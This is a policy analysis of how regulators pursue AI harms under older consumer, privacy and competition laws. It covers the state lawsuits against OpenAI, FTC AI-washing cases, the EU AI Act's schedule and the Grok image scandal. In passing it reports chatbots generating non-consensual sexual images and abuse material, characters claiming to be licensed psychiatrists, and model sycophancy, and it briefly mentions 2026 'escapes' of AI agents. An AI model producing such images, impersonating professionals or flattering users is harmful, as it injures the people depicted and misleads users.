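# Why enforcers reach for old laws first when new technology causes harm

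## How an enforcement case begins and which laws are on offer

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Their central charge was that the company had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). All eight sued under state consumer protection laws, which legislators wrote for commerce in general, not for artificial intelligence.

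Several governments have passed laws specifically about AI, but authorities that take action against AI companies often use general laws that would apply equally to a car dealer or a maker of diet pills. This is partly because of how these authorities work.

### The enforcers

An enforcer is a public body that can investigate and punish breaches of a law. Parents who sue a chatbot company over a child's death are not enforcers, although an enforcer may get its first facts from their lawsuits.

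In the United States, the main federal enforcer of consumer law is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement of competition law with the Department of Justice. Its best-known power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Congress put some businesses, such as banks and telephone carriers, outside the FTC's authority. States have their own versions of Section 5, which broadly ban misleading or unfairly harmful business conduct. According to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026), every state and the District of Columbia has authorized its chief lawyer, the attorney general, to enforce such a law.

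Attorneys general often act in groups. In August 2025, 44 of them, from both parties, wrote to large AI companies about chatbots and children and warned that they would use the legal tools they had, according to National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026). The Justice Department can prosecute fraud or price fixing that involves AI, but it also runs a task force that challenges state AI laws in court.

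In the European Union, national authorities share enforcement with the European Commission, the EU's executive. Each member state has a data protection authority, such as Italy's Garante or France's CNIL. The Commission enforces competition law alongside national competition authorities. Its AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as the one behind a chatbot. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces both competition and consumer law, while a separate regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, enforces data protection law.

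### Older laws and AI-specific laws

An older law is a law that legislators did not write for AI, whatever its age. Three bodies of older law matter most.

Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead their customers or harm them unfairly. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement over a generative AI product for healthcare. The state used the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act to object to misleading claims about the product's accuracy, as the law firm Buchalter notes in *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026).

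Data protection law governs what organizations may do with information about identifiable people. The main European statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, accused OpenAI of breaching it, and ChatGPT went offline there. The service returned after OpenAI agreed to check users' ages and to let Europeans block the use of their information for training, according to BusinessLIVE's *Regulators turn to old laws to keep ChatGPT in check*.

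Competition law forbids rivals from fixing prices together. It also forbids a powerful firm from using its position to shut out competitors or exploit customers, which EU lawyers call abuse of dominance. If competing landlords all let one program set their rents, and the program keeps the rents high, an enforcer can treat the arrangement as price fixing carried out through software.

In February 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, issued a memorandum on how the state's existing statutes apply to AI, covering civil rights law as well as the three bodies of law above. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, also asked the court to treat the marketing of ChatGPT as a public nuisance. The campaign group EPIC writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption." That is right, but it leaves open whether an enforcer can prove each element of an old offence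 against a chatbot. Tong's memorandum doesn't settle this either, because it gives an enforcer's view of its own powers, which courts need not share.

An AI-specific law is one whose duties apply because a product or practice uses AI. A simple test is whether the duty would still apply if the AI were removed from the facts. A company may not lie about the accuracy of a medical chatbot or a thermometer, so the ban on lying belongs to older law. New York City's hiring-algorithm law is AI-specific because its duties don't apply to an employer who reads every application by hand. Employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates must first obtain an independent audit of the tool for bias, publish a summary and notify the candidates.

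Two larger statutes pass the same test. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which takes effect in stages, bans some uses of AI, places heavy obligations on systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and sets separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53 is a frontier AI law, meaning one for developers of the most capable models, and it covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these companies must publish their safety plans, and all covered developers must report dangerous incidents to the state.

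| Enforcer | Older laws it can use | AI-specific laws it can use |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Section 5, competition law | No general AI statute |
| State attorneys general | State consumer, privacy and competition laws | Depends on the state; SB 53 in California |
| New York City's consumer and worker protection department | City consumer law | Hiring-algorithm law |
| National data protection authorities in the EU | GDPR | Parts of the AI Act in some countries |
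| European Commission | Competition law | AI Act rules on general-purpose AI models, through the AI Office |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Consumer and competition law | None |

"Old" needs a careful definition because sorting laws by date would misclassify some cases. Britain overhauled its consumer enforcement with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in 2024, the same year the EU adopted the AI Act. A CMA fine against a chatbot company under the British statute would show the strength of general law with modern powers, because the statute also applies to gyms and airlines. Sorting by date would instead count the fine as a success for new legislation.

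Some cases are hard to classify as old or new law. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions that a machine makes alone, and in 2023 the CNIL was considering whether to use this provision against AI. The provision counts as older law because it can apply to a simple scoring formula in a spreadsheet as well as to a neural network. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that manipulate their systems' behavior in ways consumers would not expect. The statement is about AI, but the duty is still the Section 5 ban on deception.

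The table also helps show what a case can prove about an enforcer's preferences. An office with no AI statute can only use older laws, so its use of one is not evidence that it prefers them. Massimiliano Cimnaghi, a data governance expert at the consultancy BIP, said in 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, that without AI regulations governments could only apply existing rules. Better evidence comes from offices that have both kinds of law, such as California's attorney general, in cases where they could have used either.

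### The steps of a case

A case usually starts with somebody outside the authority. Reuters' *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), a guide for companies that face state attorneys general, lists the common triggers as a run of consumer complaints, a whistleblower or a prominent news story. Staff lawyers do most of the early work. They share information with other states on weekly calls, read complaints, study the company's advertising and sometimes pose as customers. They also draw on private lawsuits. Iowa's petition against OpenAI, for example, cited earlier suits by parents who blame ChatGPT for a child's death, as Opsahl (2026) reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*.

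Starting a case from consumer complaints probably favors the use of consumer law. People who complain to a consumer office describe a product that misled or injured them, and that description is close to the wording of a consumer statute even before a lawyer reviews it.

Next the authority demands documents. In the US it usually does this with a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that needs no lawsuit. *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021), the handbook of the National Association of Attorneys General, explains that most attorneys general get this power from their consumer protection statutes, and that many can also require sworn statements and written answers. The FTC (2025) describes a similar procedure for its own demands. A company may petition the Commission to narrow or cancel a demand, the Commission may ask a court to enforce it, and a company that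 then defies the court faces penalties for contempt. A consumer statute therefore lets an office investigate an AI company long before it has to prove anything, which is a practical reason to use the statute apart from the offence it defines.

Several states sent OpenAI such a demand in June 2026, though ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) did not identify them. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quoted the Wall Street Journal's account of the demand, which sought documents on advertising, user retention, health data, minors and seniors, and "model sycophancy," a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. According to the Reuters guide, states often know what their case will look like by the time they send a demand. These states may have known too, but their list is broad enough to support a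 privacy case as well as a consumer one.

Enforcers then choose a legal theory, which is a claim that particular facts break a particular law. Buchalter describes how existing laws apply to AI under the Connecticut memorandum. If an AI system influences who gets a job or a loan, the allegation is discrimination. If a company keeps personal data and ignores a request to delete it, the allegation is a privacy violation. Overstated claims about what a system can do are treated as deception, and pricing tools that coordinate a market are treated as a restraint of trade. Buchalter advises companies on these risks, so it has some interest in making them sound urgent, but the Texas settlement shows that at least one of these theories has worked in practice.

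To prove deception under Section 5, the FTC must identify a statement, omission or practice that is material and likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. Material roughly means that it could affect the consumer's choice. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Suppose a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Neither theory requires the FTC to explain why the model produced that answer. A deception case would depend on what the company told customers about the product's reliability. An unfairness case would not require any claim about reliability, but the company will argue that the user could have asked a doctor and that the chatbot helps many more people than it harms.

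After that the two sides negotiate or go to court. Lawyers for the company meet the staff, submit written arguments and try to narrow the claims. Many cases end here with a settlement order, an agreed outcome that binds the company. Settling is quicker for everybody, but it closes the case without a judgment on the law, so the legal theory remains untested. State attorneys general can often settle without filing a complaint. At the FTC, a company can consent to an order without admitting liability, and the Commission then normally takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. A company that contests the case goes before an administrative law judge and can appeal to the full Commission, then to a federal court.

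The last step is the penalty or order, and systems differ in who decides it. A European data protection authority can impose a fine itself, and the company must go to court to undo it. A state attorney general who sues has to persuade a judge first. The eight states suing OpenAI want court orders that would change how ChatGPT operates, along with civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The FTC can issue its own orders, but it generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first breach of Section 5 alone. Once a company violates a final order, a federal court can impose a penalty for each violation. Britain has moved its consumer regime toward the European model, and the CMA can now investigate and fine companies directly, as Hobson, Caro and Pyrtek (2026) explain in *CMA's 5-Point Plan Signals Shift in Enforcement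 Priorities*.

### Five questions about each law

An enforcer with a harm in front of it and several statutes on the shelf has to settle five things about each of them:

1. Is this law in force, and is it mine to use?
2. Do the facts fit it?
3. Have courts accepted a case like this before?
4. What can I win?
5. Do I have the people to do it?

Published guidance supports most of the list, although it covers the choice of cases rather than statutes. The CMA (2023) weighs five considerations when it decides what to take on: fit with its strategy, likely impact, whether another body is better placed to act, its own capacity, and risk. Capacity matches the question about people. Impact is close to the question about winnings, and it includes the value of clarifying how the law applies. Risk includes the danger of litigation and the chance of failure. A small chance of success can be reason enough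 to drop a project, though a large possible benefit may justify the risk. This exception matters for AI because if enforcers applied the third question strictly, nobody would ever bring the first case of its kind.

The answers to the questions can also conflict. In France, the Defender of Rights usually handles discrimination claims, so AI bias would normally have been its responsibility. The CNIL took the lead in 2023 because the Defender lacked expertise in the subject. The CNIL had the staff, but it was unclear whether the law it enforced fit the problem. Its technology lead, Bertrand Pailhes, said of the GDPR provision on automated decisions, "I can't say if it is enough, legally."

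Enforcement offices choose cases and laws less deliberately than a numbered list suggests. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, advises competition authorities to set out their criteria for choosing cases, but concedes that staff experience and established rules of thumb will probably guide many decisions. A lawyer who has brought thirty deception cases may start another without asking whether a different statute would work better. Habit and careful calculation would both lead this lawyer to an older law, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which one was behind the choice.

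## How often enforcers use older laws against AI

Law firms, academics and regulators have each counted some AI-related enforcement, but apparently nobody has counted all of it. Where their figures show which law an enforcer used, it is nearly always an older one. The counts are much less useful for judging whether enforcers prefer older laws.

### US states

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) has the best count of state enforcement. Troutman, a law firm that defends companies in these cases, has a database of 307 actions by state attorneys general and specialist privacy regulators from 2020 to April 2026. The firm classifies each action under one subject, with 203 under privacy, 68 under cybersecurity and 36 under AI. Of the AI actions, one predates 2024, nine date from 2024, 14 from 2025 and 12 from the first four months of 2026.

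Troutman counts guidance, advisories and announcements of priorities as "actions", along with lawsuits, settlements and civil investigative demands. Seven of the 12 AI actions in early 2026 were guidance, advisories or announcements, and an eighth was a letter from 42 attorneys general to Congress. The other four were matters against companies, led by Kentucky, California, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Across the whole database, 259 of the 307 entries (84%) are investigations or actions against particular targets, compared with a third of the AI entries in early 2026. Troutman projects about 36 AI actions for the full year, but if the first four months were typical, only about 12 of them would target particular companies.

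Other choices lower the count. Each action gets a single subject, so a case about a chatbot's handling of children's data could be counted under privacy instead of AI. Troutman also left out 37 robocall actions that North Carolina filed on one day in August 2025 because they would have skewed the totals. That seems reasonable, but it shows how much the totals depend on what the firm treats as one action.

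The database labels the 36 actions by subject rather than by statute, so readers can't use it to calculate what share relied on older laws. Thirteen are labeled "unfair or deceptive AI practices," which is close to the wording of a consumer statute, but the label could describe guidance as easily as a lawsuit.

*Compliance in the wild west* (Taylor, Friedman and Waltz, 2026), an article by three of the firm's lawyers, is the better source on which laws enforcers use. It reports that attorneys general are turning first to consumer protection statutes, and also to competition, privacy and licensing law. In one of its examples, Pennsylvania's Department of State took the chatbot company Character.AI to court for the unlicensed practice of medicine. According to the complaint, some of the company's chatbot characters posed as psychiatrists and claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licenses. The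 case seems to fall outside Troutman's count, because a licensing department is neither an attorney general nor a privacy regulator.

There are also reasons to be careful with the data. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Regulatory Intelligence Platform* (2026) says that the firm used AI to collect and curate the records, which it offers to clients as a service. A firm that sells legal defense has some interest in describing enforcement as "a wave," as Troutman does. The database also lists an AI action by a coalition of 57 states and territories. The fifty states, the District of Columbia and the five inhabited territories add up to 56, so at least that entry needs checking.

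### The FTC

The FTC has no general AI statute, so its AI cases rest on Section 5 and other older laws. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 cases between 2024 and May 2026 over "AI-washing," meaning false or inflated claims about an AI product. In the thirteenth, the agency accused three marketing companies of deceiving people about an AI-powered "Active Listening" tool. Seven of the last eight cases concerned claims sellers made to other businesses.

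This is a count of actual cases, unlike much of Troutman's, but it covers only one kind of wrong. The same period includes Operation AI Comply, a group of cases the FTC announced in September 2024. Most of its targets had made promises about AI products, such as an "AI Lawyer" service or tools that would earn money through online shops. But one target had promoted a tool that let customers create fake reviews, and that complaint was about what people did with the AI.

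Politics also affects the number of cases. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its investigations for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation" and to reconsider past orders on the same ground, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The FTC still seems to be acting against misleading claims about AI, or AI-washing, and Fleischaker (2026) judges in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that scrutiny of such claims has intensified since 2024. But a count of AI-washing cases can't show whether the FTC has dropped other kinds of AI case.

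### Federal court opinions

For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched the US government's online archive for federal court opinions (judges' written reasons for their decisions) with the term "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. They found 727. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026.

The researchers then defined seven kinds of dispute, refined the definitions on batches of ten opinions, and had the language model GPT-5 sort the rest. They checked a random 50 by hand and measured agreement at 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

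| Kind of dispute | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share of the 342 outside the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 39% | n/a |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% | 39% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15% | 25% |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% | 13% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 7% | 11% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 4% | 6% |
| Competition | 18 | 3% | 5% |

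Most of the opinions in the first row concern people who filed court papers written by an AI tool, so they have little to do with harmful products. The other 342 opinions give a better picture. Intellectual property is the largest category among them, mainly because companies sue each other over patents, trade secrets and copyright. Consumer protection, data protection and competition together account for 147 of the 342, or 43%.

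Yu and Hutson conclude that litigants and judges deal with AI mainly through existing legal doctrines. This is very plausible, but it rests on their reading of the cases, not on a count. They chose not to tally legal arguments because opinions do not always describe them fully.

The study also covers mostly private lawsuits. Public bodies are the plaintiffs in only 21 of the 342 opinions, including the FTC's case against Click Profit, which had claimed to use AI to find profitable products for online sellers, and cases by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, against companies that misrepresented their AI. State attorneys general are probably underrepresented, because a search of federal opinions misses cases that stay in state court. Morgan Lewis' *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026) notes that companies often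 find it difficult to move state consumer cases into federal court. The search also misses cases that settle before a judge writes an opinion.

In the same study, Yu and Hutson compared the court opinions with the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms and failures. Safety failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the incidents, but no group of opinions clearly corresponds to them. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15% of incidents, against 4% of opinions. Some of the gap comes from differing definitions, and many incidents are too recent to have produced a judgment. But people and enforcers generally bring cases only when some law recognizes the harm, so all these case counts leave out most of the harms that older laws fail to cover and make those laws look more adequate than they are.

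### Europe

The European totals are much larger and even less informative about AI. The law firm CMS (2026), which maintains a public tracker of GDPR fines, had recorded 2,685 by March 2026, 440 more than in its previous annual report. Yet authorities issued 2,161 fines in 2025 alone, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*, which takes the figure from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities. The two periods differ by a few months, which can't account for a fivefold gap. Most fines probably never become public in a form that a tracker can pick up.

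Neither total counts AI cases separately, and there appears to be no published count of GDPR cases about AI. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* calls the regulation a "de facto enforcement framework for AI," but this is a lawyer's characterization, not a measurement. The available evidence is a list of prominent cases, many of them Italian. Slaughter and May's *To enforce or not* describes two fines by the Garante, €15 million against OpenAI in December 2024 and €5 million against Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, in April 2025. In both cases the authority objected to the legal basis for using personal data, poor transparency and the handling of users' ages.

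No fine under the EU's AI Act was on record by early December 2026. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose AI models until August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In late November the Commission was still asking companies for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure that enforcement goes further, up to removing models from the market and imposing fines.

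A fine by a national authority would be easier to miss. National authorities, not the AI Office, usually enforce the bans and transparency rules when a company builds a product on somebody else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Member states must report their fines to the Commission once a year, so a small one could go unnoticed for months. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*, a company blog, advises readers to distrust claims about fines that don't point to a primary record. Many countries were also slow to set up their authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

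Little can be inferred from the absence of fines, because a new office can't be expected to finish a case in four months. The Garante accused OpenAI of breaching the GDPR in 2023 and did not fine the company until December 2024. Some of the AI Act also does not apply yet, because the EU postponed the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring to December 2027. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that shortages of staff and money have hampered enforcement as well.

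### Preference or lack of choice

Suppose a researcher collected 100 enforcement cases about AI and found that nearly all of them used older laws. If an AI-specific law was available in only ten of the cases, this would not show that enforcers prefer older laws, because the other 90 cases had no AI-specific law to use. The invented figures below show how many cases would use older laws under three different attitudes among enforcers.

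| Situation | Cases | Office that always chooses the AI-specific law if it can | Office with no preference | Office that strongly prefers older laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only older laws available | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Both kinds available | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| All cases | 100 | 90 | 95 | 99 |

Even an office that uses the AI-specific law at every opportunity still uses older laws in 90% of its cases. The totals for the three offices differ by at most nine cases, and disputes over what counts as an AI case could easily obscure a difference that small. A preference can show only in the middle row, where the offices differ greatly.

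The real numbers are probably close to this. Morgan Lewis names only California, Colorado, New York and Texas as examples of US states with AI-specific laws, and most of those laws cover narrow subjects. The FTC's 13 cases all belong in the top row, as do the GDPR fines that the Garante imposed on OpenAI and Luka before anyone could enforce the AI Act against a chatbot company.

Ten cases would not be strong evidence of a preference for older laws either. An office that chose between older and newer laws by coin toss would use the older ones in seven or more of ten cases about one time in six. Offices also copy one another and coordinate, so ten cases from ten states may reflect only two or three independent decisions.

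Sorting cases into the two rows takes some judgment. A statute in force may not be an option for an enforcer, because it doesn't cover the facts or because a different office enforces it. Some enforcers charge a company under both kinds of law, which shows no preference for either. The table also leaves out harms that only an AI-specific law covers. An office that dislikes its AI statute might bring no case over such a harm, and a count of cases wouldn't show that decision.

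A New York case about personalized prices would be a fair test of whether enforcers reach for older laws first. Taylor and colleagues explain that the state's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires a notice when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price. If a shop hid the practice, the attorney general might be able to choose between that act and the older general consumer statute.

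The cases discussed later differ in how well they meet this standard. The states' suits against OpenAI can show a preference for older laws only where a suing state also had an AI statute that covered the same conduct. The 2026 escapes of AI agents may be a better test, since the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 had both been enacted by then, although it is disputed how far the AI Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing.

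## Which laws are in force when a harm occurs

Enforcers may be unable to use a law for years after a legislature passes it. Large statutes usually take effect in stages. Each part covers only conduct after the date it takes effect, because courts generally don't let the state punish an act that broke no rule when it happened. A statute also gives its powers only to the bodies it names.

Suppose a company's hiring software in the EU turns away older applicants in March 2027. The AI Act sets detailed duties for hiring software, but they do not apply until December 2, 2027, so an authority that wants to act will have to use discrimination law or the GDPR. This is true even if it opens the case in 2029, because the applicable law depends on when the conduct occurred. American enforcers work under the same limits, and they also face the risk that federal officials will persuade a court to block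 a state's AI statute.

### The AI Act's calendar

The EU gave different parts of the AI Act different start dates. In July 2026, it changed some of those dates and added a new ban through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

| Date | What happens | Can anybody enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act, which enters into force on August 1 | No duties apply yet |
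| February 2, 2025 | Eight banned practices | National authorities, with fines possible from August 2025 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for states to name their authorities | Not against model developers for another year |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models; most transparency rules | AI Office and national authorities |
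| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | AI Office or national authorities, depending on the company |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) | Mostly national authorities |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) | Mostly national authorities |

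From August 2025 to August 2026, developers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, describes this as a year for companies to adapt. The Commission can now demand technical documents, test a model and order changes to it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

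The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before the duties for hiring software and other listed uses would have begun. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, attribute the postponement mainly to delays with the technical standards and the national authorities. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the change further delays important safeguards.

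Some systems will remain outside the duties even after the new dates. A company that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the start date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems that public authorities use are an exception. The hiring company in the example could therefore sell unchanged software to private employers in 2028, and an enforcer would still depend on older law.

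### Who had been named to enforce it

Member states had until August 2, 2025, to name their authorities. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of public records, 13 of the 27 had not announced any by July 23. The other 14 had public plans, but Bulgaria's and Germany's were unofficial. Of all 27 states, 21 had not submitted an implementing law by then.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's later figure of eight, for March 2026, covers only formal notices to the Commission, while the study's figure of 14 included drafts and announcements, so the difference does not show a decline. The Commission says national authorities began enforcing the Act alongside the AI Office in August 2026, but this can be true only of countries that have an authority with the legal power to act.

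*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* gives three explanations for the delay. Some governments struggled to divide the work between existing offices, as France reportedly did for months. Parliaments were slow. Luxembourg's government submitted its bill months before the deadline, but legislators were still reviewing it when the deadline passed. Politics also interfered, as in Germany, which held an early election in 2025.

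Most of the 14 plans assigned enforcement to existing institutions, and several assigned part of it to data protection authorities. In those countries, the same office may eventually enforce both the GDPR and parts of the AI Act. So far, the shortage of named enforcers has left some countries with nobody to apply the AI Act rules already in force, and has given the EU a reason to postpone the rest.

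### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. xAI, which developed Grok, also owned X at the time. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes that a picture and a few words were enough, and that some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 3 million sexually explicit images and 20,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to Eunews. Vergnolle says there were at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The group scaled up its totals from a sample, so "at least" is too confident, but even half as many images would be a very large number.

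Five authorities that took up the matter all relied on laws that legislators had not written for AI.

| Authority | Law | First public step | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | Investigation of X, January 12, 2026 | Deciding whether X broke the law, October 2026 |
| California's attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices | Investigation of xAI, January 14, 2026 | Letter of January 16 demanding that xAI stop |
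| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation of X, late January 2026 | Undecided, December 2026 |
| UK data protection authority | UK data protection law | Investigations of X and xAI, February 3, 2026 | Investigations opened |
| Irish data protection authority | GDPR | Inquiry into X, February 17, 2026 | Inquiry opened |

For California and the two data protection authorities, the last column gives an early step, and later ones may have followed.

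The choice of law also affected which company enforcers pursued. The Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, regulate services where people share content, so Ofcom and the Commission investigated X. California's deepfake law covers those who make or spread the images, so the state's attorney general pursued xAI. Of the five laws, it comes closest to being specific to AI, but it also covers images altered digitally without AI. An amendment that took effect on January 1, 2026, gave public prosecutors the power to sue under it. If the attorney general had acted two weeks earlier, he would have had to rely on other statutes.

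#### The Commission's case

The DSA requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create. X would owe this duty even if people had made the images by hand, which is why the DSA counts as older law. X had filed three annual risk reports, and according to Vergnolle none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item." She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a system related to it. Whether it was could become the main legal dispute, because X's users could reach Grok in several ways, including on a separate website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) cites a Wired investigation that found dozens of such images still on Grok.com in June, five months after xAI announced restrictions.

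Prabhat Agarwal, who heads the Commission's unit for digital services and platforms, would not promise members of the European Parliament an end date for the investigation. He explained that companies challenge the Commission's choice of procedure more than the substance of its cases, Andrews reports in *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. He also said that the DSA covers a platform's systems, not individual images, and that national authorities could order the removal of an illegal image within hours.

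The Commission's earlier case against X suggests how long enforcement can take. The Commission opened it in December 2023 and fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaches unrelated to Grok. The EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

#### Ofcom's case

Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. The company changed its systems, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of its investigation to illegal content and complaint handling, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). An open investigation can therefore change a company's conduct before any ruling, although publicity alone might have prompted some of X's changes.

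Ofcom itself has complained that its strongest powers are slow. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety group, explains that only a court can order measures that cut a service off from its British income or users. Even an urgent interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order interim changes itself in urgent cases. The Online Safety Act was in force and Ofcom was the right body to use it, but Ofcom lacked a tool suited to a flood of images over a few weeks.

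### Why the AI Act's original bans did not settle the matter

The AI Act's first eight bans began to apply in February 2025, almost a year before the Grok images, but none mentions sexual images. They cover harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile, mass collection of face images, emotion recognition at work or school, sorting people by sensitive traits inferred from their bodies, and most live face recognition by police in public.

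A lawyer could have tried the first two, but both concern systems that cause harm by distorting a person's behavior. The woman in a faked picture may never have used Grok, and the image harms her without changing anything she does. Scraping photographs to build a face recognition database is also different from altering one photograph.

The omission was partly political. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Andrews that negotiators never envisaged an outright ban on such apps. "Bans were considered almost toxic," she said, especially by member states. In January 2026 more than 50 members of the Parliament asked the Commission whether existing law banned the apps. Agarwal replied at the hearing that the AI Act might be the place to look, but this did not give enforcers an offence to charge.

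### The ban on nudification apps

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, before the scandal, to simplify the AI Act. Members of the Parliament then used it to add a ban. According to Eunews, they formed this plan in mid-January, and on March 18 the responsible committees backed the amendments by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal on May 7, which the Commission announced in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived "a lacuna in the law."

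The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps starts applying on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Breaches can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to Faisal (*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

A company that provides an AI system breaks the ban if the system is intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It can also break the ban by offering a general tool without reasonable safeguards, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. An organization that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make such material. The Act doesn't normally cover private individuals, so criminal law has to deal with them. For images of adults, the ban covers only realistic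 ones, not cartoons.

An authority that wanted to apply the ban to Grok would probably rely on the rule for general tools. It would need to show that ordinary prompts reliably produced the images and that xAI's filters fell short of the state of the art. If users got around the filters, the authority would have to consider whether that was foreseeable and whether xAI then fixed the problem. It could apply the ban to images that Grok makes now, but not to those of January 2026, because the ban did not exist then.

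Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best way forward when the EU could vigorously enforce the existing ones. Her argument is strong for X, since the DSA seems to cover a platform that failed to assess its own chatbot. It is weaker for small websites that exist only to undress people in images, because the DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for manipulated sexual images. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The link was often indirect, as with the 22 members whose details appeared on pages beside a link to an AI tool. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. *Targeted and Ignored*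 concludes that most of the harm is on small sites, often based outside the EU, and that the new ban adds most to existing law on those sites.

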